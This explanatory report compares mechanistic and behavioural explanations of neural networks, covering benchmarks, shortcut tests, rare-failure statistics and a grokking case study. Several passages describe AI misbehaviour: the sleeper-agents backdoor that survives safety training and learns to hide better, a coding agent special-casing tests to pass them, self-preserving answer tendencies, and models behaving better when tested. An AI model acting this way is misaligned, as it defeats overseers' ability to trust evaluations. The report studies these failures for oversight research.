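# Mechanistic and behavioural explanations of neural networks: which better supports generalisation and oversight?

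## What is the difference between a mechanistic and a behavioural explanation?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Engineers choose the training procedure and the network's overall layout, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns a question into an answer, and they usually do not know those steps. A behavioural explanation describes regularities in what the network outputs for given kinds of input. A mechanistic explanation describes the computation between input and output, including what each part of the network does.

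Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation better predicts what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs, and which is more useful to the people who check and supervise it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for mechanistic explanations. Most of its recent work is on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are whole words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which a model might split into "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and then does arithmetic on those vectors.

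The arithmetic proceeds in layers, each made up of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In a passage about cheese, a head can bring information about "camembert" forward to a later "it". The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a table of weights, passes each number through a simple function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the results by a second table. The numbers the function produces are the outputs of the MLP's neurons.

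Heads and MLPs add their results to the running vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the vectors once that layer's heads have added their share but before its MLP has. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) At any depth, then, the vectors equal the original token vectors plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, so researchers can ask what each part contributed. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

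A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes at internal points while processing an input, change each time. A person with white-box access can read and overwrite both, while a person with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs.

Anyone who holds a network's weights can inspect every part of it, but the raw numbers explain very little. Google's PaLM 2 had 340 billion weights, by Millière and Buckner's figures, and writing the whole model out as a single formula would not explain why it answers as it does. Millière and Buckner call it the "re-description fallacy" to suppose that phrases like "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" settle questions about how the network is organised.

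### Two definitions

Barez and colleagues treat the network as a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set of outputs. Behavioural interpretability studies f through pairs (x, f(x)), where x comes from a finite test set D within X. Mechanistic interpretability studies the activations, and the weights that produce them, to explain how f produces its outputs. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to examine the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by removing a component or replacing its activation.

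With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token inputs. Any practical test set covers only a tiny fraction of them, so a behavioural claim about the rest is an extrapolation.

Mechanistic claims share some of this limitation, since researchers also run their interventions on a finite set of inputs. But the same weights operate on every input, tested or not, so a researcher who has found the mechanism that does a certain job has some reason to expect it to do that job on other inputs. The strength of that reason depends on whether the network uses the same mechanism for those inputs, which is not obvious from the weights alone.

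### Two adding machines

Suppose two machines are tested on every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and both get all 10,000 sums right. One stores all 10,000 answers in a table. The other stores only the sums of single digits and adds column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column passes 9. The behavioural explanation that the output is the sum of the inputs fits both machines.

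Given 347 + 285, the carrying machine prints 632. The table machine has no entry for this sum, so what it does depends on a detail that nobody tested. If it reads only the last two digits of each number, it will look up 47 + 85 and print 132. An inspector who had opened both machines could have predicted both results.

The inspector can also tell the machines apart within the tested range by opening them. If the inspector jams the lever that carries from the units column to the tens, 47 + 85 comes out as 122. Every other sum whose units digits add up to ten or more also comes out wrong, making 4,500 wrong answers out of 10,000, while 42 + 35 still comes out right. In the table machine, altering one entry makes only one sum wrong.

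A partial account of a mechanism can mislead, just as a partial set of tests can. A carrying machine with only three columns will fail on 999 + 1, and an inspector who described the carrying rule correctly but never counted the columns would miss this. The inspector could also have tested some longer numbers, which everyone knows to try on an adding machine. Nobody has a list of the equivalent inputs for a language model.

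### Procedures, mechanisms and causes

The example adapts one from Marr's *Vision* (1982), which used a supermarket cash register to argue that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits our rules for bills: the order of the goods should not change the total, and an item bought and then returned should cost nothing. The middle level is the procedure and the way of writing numbers it uses, such as Arabic numerals added column by column with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ for the same procedure, as when a child adds with a pencil and a cash register adds with transistors.

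A behavioural explanation addresses only the "what" part of the top level, while mechanistic interpretability mostly aims to explain the middle level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know essentially everything about the bottom level of a neural network, down to each multiplication, but still don't know what procedure the network follows. They therefore distinguish two standards for an explanation. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. A description of the carrying procedure would be behaviourally faithful to the table machine on all 10,000 tested sums, but not explanatorily faithful on any of them.

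In the philosophy of science, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. In one of its biological examples, a nerve cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. Explaining the signal means describing that whole sequence, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can name the activity that leads from one step to the next. A later "minimal" definition, now in common use and set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), drops the requirement of regularity but keeps the organised parts and activities responsible for the phenomenon. In a transformer, the parts might be heads and neurons, and the activities might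 be copying a name from one position to another or raising the score of a token.

To fill in the arrows, one has to know what causes what. The philosopher James Woodward holds that causal relationships are the ones that interventions would reveal. In Millière and Buckner's wording, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure drives both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause storms. The intervention must also be "surgical", meaning that any effect on Y must travel through X. Giving patients a useless drug is not surgical if they recover because they expect to. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually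 well, since a researcher can set any activation to any value and repeat the run exactly. It is harder to tell whether a given intervention is surgical enough, and there are formal tests for this.

Behavioural evidence can also help identify a mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the usual contrast between the two approaches misleading. Careful tests of edge cases and breakdowns can show which procedure a system follows, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways at their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, gave up their first theory of how the brain combines the images from two eyes mainly because of experiments on what people see. An internal component, in turn, only counts as part of a mechanism once someone has shown its effect on behaviour. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ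 in what they describe but can draw on much of the same evidence.

### Probes and written reasoning

Some common methods fall between the definitions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Probing needs white-box access, as mechanistic methods do, but a successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. Even if the decoding works perfectly, the pond makes no use of the word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on 300 sentences from film reviews, using a copy of BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. This copy had learned nothing, yet a probe on its activations could sort positive reviews from negative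 ones to some degree.

Barez and colleagues note that a probe can become part of a mechanistic explanation if researchers then intervene on the pattern it has found and the network's behaviour changes accordingly. Until then, the probe provides an internal signal, which is a measurement inside the network that predicts a property of interest, whether or not anyone understands why.

Chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, reads like a description of a process, but it is output that a person with black-box access can see in full. It can influence the answer because the model uses its earlier tokens as input when it produces later ones, but it may not accurately describe the model's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which written explanations did not match the computation, and notes that many plausible explanations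 can be fitted to the same behaviour. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

If a behavioural explanation predicts well, does it matter how it differs from a mechanistic one? Realists and instrumentalists have long had a similar dispute about science in general. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can see. Their best-known argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* traces to Hilary Putnam, is that the success of science would be a miracle if these theories were not at least approximately true. Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for prediction and other practical ends, as the article *Instrumentalism* puts it, and do not require them to describe the world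 accurately. Bas van Fraassen, another critic of realism, replied to Putnam that successful theories need no more explaining than well-adapted animals do, because unsuccessful theories, like poorly adapted animals, have died out.

Much mechanistic interpretability research tends to be realist about explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, argue that each network contains a single underlying explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) challenges that view, reporting that many incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour even under strict causal requirements. These explanations can involve different procedures or different locations inside the network. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, because biologists work well with organs, cells and molecules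 at once. The activations themselves are not in dispute, but it remains open whether they support only one simplified account of what they are doing. At present the evidence seems to favour those who doubt it.

An instrumentalist can still have good reason to study a network's internals. The carrying procedure is useful because it gives the right answer to 347 + 285. On this view, a mechanistic explanation has to help predict or control something that an easier behavioural one does not, and describing the internals is not enough by itself. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic work uses computing power and researchers' time, and slows experiments.

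### Four uses for an explanation

What counts as better also depends on the job, and four jobs tend to run together in these debates.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that predicting a system's behaviour on new inputs requires knowing how its parts work together, because no one can test every input. They cite CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Sticking a label on an apple is itself an easy behavioural test, but knowing about the neurons gives people a reason to try it.

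Further training changes a network's weights, so predicting its effects means predicting a network that does not exist yet. Changing one stored number in the table machine changes one sum. In the carrying machine, changing the stored value for "7 above 5" changes 199 of the 10,000 tested sums and an unlimited number of longer ones. Nobody could predict this difference from the machines' behaviour before the change.

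Auditing a model before release means looking for flaws that its developers may not know about. Barez and colleagues argue for mechanistic analysis partly because behavioural tests can confirm that a dangerous capability is present but cannot show that it is absent. They also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation cannot show absence either. But auditors may need only a lead that they can follow up with ordinary tests.

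Monitoring a model in use means checking each input and output quickly and with little computation. An internal signal may be enough for this, even without an explanation of why it works. Sailors relied on barometers to warn them of storms, although the needle has no effect on the weather. The warnings would be unreliable if someone could move the needle, or if the barometer were used where pressure and storms no longer went together.

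## How much can input-output testing establish?

Most of what people know about language models comes from running them on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. To generalise from these results to untested inputs, people need a reason to think those inputs resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. Careful test design can supply that reason for some kinds of failure but not for others.

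### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and people usually report the result as one average. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can tell from this figure which AIME questions the model will get right, even when one question is very easy and another very hard.

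The average also depends on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of one set of science questions right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would push the same model's score below 40%. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of this research, notes that one model can score above 90% on some "reasoning" tests and below 15% on more demanding ones.

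Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Barez and colleagues note that a model's score can rise just because even a single copy of the questions got into its training text, a problem called contamination. A benchmark saturates when models reach its highest achievable score, and it then no longer shows what failures remain. Writing new questions and keeping them private fixes both problems for a while.

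### Testing for a suspected shortcut

A test can reveal more if its designer starts with a guess about how the model gets its answers. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, answered "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. Training on MNLI did little to discourage this shortcut, because 2,158 of the training examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it.

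The shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which does imply "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply this. The two sentences are close to what linguists call a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the feature under test. If a model gives the same answer to both, word order is not affecting its answer.

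McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 such items from templates to make a test called HANS. It covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of the items. Four models that did well on MNLI's own test were nearly always right on that half, but most of their scores on the other half were below 10%. A model that was merely confused would have been right about half the time, so scores this low are good evidence that the models used the shortcut. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

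Models with similar scores on an ordinary test can perform very differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. They tested the copies in-distribution, on new MNLI questions from the same source as the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. They also tested the copies out-of-distribution, on HANS items that differed from the training examples in a systematic way. On items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

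According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that did well on these items and the copies that failed had weights in separate "basins". Within a basin, researchers can gradually change one network's weights into another's without passing through networks that do badly at the task. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite further evidence that such groups of networks have different internal mechanisms.

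The 100 copies resemble the two adding machines, which also agreed on every ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues told the copies apart without looking inside them, by choosing better inputs. But they had to think of the shortcut before they could choose those inputs, and the standard test did not reveal a problem.

### Testing agents by what they do along the way

Many language models now work as agents, taking a series of actions such as browsing websites or editing files. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that most evaluations of agents measure only whether the agent completed the task. They borrow the term "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes lead to the same outcome. For example, two negotiators might win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

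In one of their examples, two coding agents have to fix a bug, and both end up with code that passes every automatic check. One agent has written special cases for the inputs that the checks use, while the other has repaired the underlying fault. Cherep and colleagues put the problem formally. Let π_A and π_B be the two agents' policies (their ways of choosing actions), M the success score, and φ the property that matters, here whether the repair is general. If

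M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a second measurement, B, calculated from the agents' actions, which must differ whenever φ differs. For the coding agents, B could include the size of the edits and the structure of the new code.

Researchers can look for an agent's strategy in the record of its actions. In earlier experiments on a task with a series of choices, Cherep and colleagues distinguished agents that sought the best option from agents that settled for one that was good enough. They also found brittle rules of thumb that did not always affect the agents' payoffs, so payoffs alone would not have revealed them.

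Another method is controlled perturbation, which means changing one feature of the environment and holding the rest fixed. Cherep and colleagues built software that sits between an agent and a shopping website and alters a price, a rating or a sales nudge before the agent sees the page. Because the experimenters choose the alteration, they know what caused any change in what the agent buys. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature the experimenters varied. This is causal evidence in Woodward's sense, but the experiment intervenes on the input, so it doesn't show how the network gets from a higher rating to a purchase.

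Perturbing a system's inputs can also show what it depends on. Cherep and colleagues describe an older study that compared neural networks trained to make simulated robots walk with a simple oscillator that repeats a rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained networks got much worse, while the oscillator kept working.

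Cherep and colleagues make a convincing case against scoring agents by outcomes alone. But their definition of a behavioural test is harder to satisfy than it looks, because it requires B to differ for every pair of agents that differ in φ. A tester can calculate B only from actions in existing environments, so two agents that act alike in all of those environments but differently elsewhere will get the same B, even if they differ in φ.

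Cherep and colleagues regard mechanistic interpretability as a complement to behavioural testing, because researchers can find a pattern with behavioural tests and then use mechanistic methods to investigate how the network produces it. They also argue that findings about a network's internals are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. If so, an accurate mechanistic explanation could still not help much with predicting behaviour.

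### Predicting performance on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tried to build a behavioural account that would predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each for one kind of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs. Two of the guides cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or more for each demand. In one puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

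OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86). The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hard questions would lower its average score but should leave its ability about the same.

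For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. A benchmark average also scores 0.5 because it assigns the same probability to every question.

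The classifier based on the demand scales had an average AUC-ROC, weighted towards the stronger models, of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. This fell to 0.81 when whole tasks were kept out of its training and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were. A much larger predictor, a language model trained on the question text, matched the classifier on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The classifier also gave more accurate probabilities, which on familiar tasks were off by about one percentage point on average, compared with about four for the larger predictor.

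A behavioural account can predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of question, and a description of the questions' general demands carries over better than patterns in their wording. Still, an AUC-ROC of 0.75 means that if one question the model answers correctly is paired with one it gets wrong, the predictor ranks them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. The decline was largest for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of it to a shortage of very hard questions. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, is now well behind the frontier. Microsoft reports about 88% prediction accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper, however, gives AUC-ROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks, and an AUC-ROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

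Zhou and colleagues describe their method as causal explanation. If a question demands level 4 of some ability and the model has level 2, they can predict failure and name the ability that fell short. In this report's terms, it is still a behavioural explanation, because the abilities summarise past successes and nobody has intervened on the model's internals. The method also covers only what a model can do, while many safety questions are about what it tends to do, such as whether it will deceive a user when that would help it finish a task. In the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors lists such propensities as a future extension.

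### What zero failures can show

Safety testers often look for something that should never happen, and often they don't find it. Suppose that a model fails on a proportion p of inputs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate: if the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

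After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a model used 10 million times will fail about 10,000 times. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general formula: catching a failure of rate ε with probability 1 − η takes at least ln(1/η)/ε trials. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion clean trials.

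The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one request amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Resemblance is hard to judge if nobody has specified the use. Six outside reviewers ran into this problem when they spent three months on a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind argued, largely from behavioural tests, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers' report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), criticises the document for not making clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or where in Google people would use it. It adds that developers are trying to improve many of the abilities in question, so a finding that a model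 lacks them may soon be out of date.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can get below the 3/n bound if they measure more than pass or fail. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers to the query.

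They then use the worst queries in the test to estimate how much worse the worst queries in a larger set would be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory suggests that −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n for large n, and their data mostly confirm this. They fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

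Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The tester can predict this even if none of the 1,000 test queries produced a harmful answer.

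Jones and colleagues had another model generate many requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tried the method on them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

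They also varied the standing instructions that developers give a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both experiments used synthetic questions, and a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

The method avoids running billions of tests by assuming that a curve has a particular shape. Jones and colleagues checked that assumption only for deployments up to a few hundred or a few thousand times larger than the test, and real deployments can be far larger. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. Such changes could make a failure that was rare in testing common in use, and neither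 this method nor the 3/n bound accounts for that.

### Triggers

Such failures need no malice. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that the manufacturer has rarely tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter. In his notation, the condition that sets off the failure has probability ε in testing and δ in use. L is the difference in average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. He proves that for any way of estimating the risk in use from m random test inputs, there is some model for which the average error is at least

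(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but in half of all uses, and always causes the maximum loss. After 3,000 tests, the chance that the testers have seen it is about 0.3%, and the bound on their error is about 0.12. Choosing inputs cleverly does not help in the worst case, where the triggering inputs are scattered as if at random and each new guess has the same probability ε of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned so far.

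Researchers can also plant a trigger on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety methods of the time, including further training on examples of good behaviour, training on people's ratings, and adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The trigger survived all of them, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. A likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well on inputs without the trigger, so training on those inputs does little to change the part of the model that responds to 2024.

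A tester who thought of changing the year would have found this trigger in minutes. Because the researchers planted it, the experiment cannot show how often anything similar arises in ordinary training, but it does show that good behaviour during and after safety training is weak evidence that a trigger is absent. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would create the same problem without a planted trigger.

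### Which failures could better tests catch?

Better tests can catch a failure if someone can describe in advance the kind of input that would trigger it. This was true of the word-overlap shortcut, the car in snow, and the coding agent that wrote special cases for the checks. Ideas for what to test may come from mechanistic findings, but they may also come from experience with other models, user reports or a good theory of the task. The test is then usually easy to run, and it shows directly what the model does.

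When failures are rare but spread through ordinary use, whether testing is enough depends on how many trials the budget allows and what failure rate is tolerable. No finite number of trials without a failure can show that the rate is zero. A rate below one in 3,000 may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but it would not be for instructions for a biological weapon.

Input-output testing cannot realistically find a trigger that works like a password. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for ten billion years would cover about 3 × 10^26 of the 10^94 possible twenty-token inputs. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone with a secret key can build triggers that no tester without the key could find in a practical amount of time, however the tester chose the inputs.

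Srivastava concludes that to get worst-case guarantees, developers need something besides black-box tests, such as interpretability, limits built into the system or monitoring during use. His result for white-box access gives the number of samples a tester needs to estimate the risk with a probe that reads the trigger from inside the network. With a fairly good probe, estimating the risk to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples. This result is more limited than his conclusion might suggest, because it assumes the tester already has a probe that detects the trigger better than chance. It also lets the tester draw samples from real use, which the black-box testers in his comparison never see.

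## What does a full mechanistic explanation of a small network look like?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a small trained transformer and worked out how it does addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Their account became the model for what a complete mechanistic explanation might be, although later researchers have revised part of it.

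The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Addition on a clock face

Hours on a clock add modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They sum to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

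The network has no dial, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. On a clock whose hand has length 1, the cosine is the height of the tip above the centre and the sine is its distance to the right. So 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry then add the angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

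For 9 and 5 these give 0.5 and 0.87, which is the position of 2.

The last step compares this position with every candidate answer c by computing the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for one unit, here 30 degrees. For c = 2 the angle is 360 degrees, so the score is 1, the highest possible. The score is 0.87 for c = 3 and −1 for c = 8, which is on the opposite side of the dial from 2.

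With 113 numbers on one dial, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would make them hard to tell apart. The network uses five dials instead. On each dial, one unit moves the hand by k/113 of a turn, where k is one of the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the first dial, one unit is nearly 45 degrees, so the right answer's neighbours score only 0.71. But eight units make almost a full turn, so a candidate that is off by eight scores 0.998. On the second dial, the same candidate scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the candidate that is off by eight totals about 1.4.

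### The evidence for the mechanism

If the network works this way, its weights should contain waves. Nanda and colleagues looked for them with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. In the table of vectors representing the input numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, were enough to reproduce the weights that turn neuron outputs into scores, with an error under 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

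The researchers then tried ablation, removing or neutralising a component and measuring the effect on the loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten patterns in the neurons' output halved the loss, and removing only those patterns raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

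This is strong evidence that the network depends on the five frequencies and little else. But nobody needs the mechanism to predict this network's answers, because a computer can run it on all 12,769 pairs in moments. The explanation was more useful for understanding how the network learned.

### Grokking

Early in training, the network got every training example right but did badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training examples), then rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022, called it grokking. Judged only by its accuracy on new pairs, the network seems to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn the task.

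Nanda and colleagues used the mechanism to define two other measures. For restricted loss, they keep only the key frequencies in the scores, so the loss falls as the trigonometric procedure improves. For excluded loss, they delete the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training examples. This loss stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

These measures divide the training run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually replaced memorisation with a trigonometric method. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost the rest of the memorised solution, and its performance on new pairs jumped only in this phase.

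The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The trigonometric procedure needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok, and networks with enough training data generalised without a delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the idea of competition between memorising and generalising parts of a network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) applies the mechanism in networks designed to leave no room for storing sums in other ways, with the aim of skipping the memorising phase.

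The two measures changed steadily, whereas test accuracy jumped. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate the measures only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and reported that some did not learn the procedure above, which they named the Clock. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines together, and attention makes that easier. In some networks they fixed the attention so that it always mixed the two inputs equally, and these networks seemed to use a different procedure, which they called the Pizza.

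The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 9 and 5 on a clock, this point lies between the centre and 7. Every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock, such as 12 and 2 or 3 and 11, also has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network therefore only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, as if the face were cut into thin slices. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross.

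The scores reflect this weakness. On one dial, the Pizza gives candidate c a score of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

while the Clock's score has only the second factor. The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the dial. After isolating one dial in a network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With one dial this network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%, so the dials cover for each other's weak spots.

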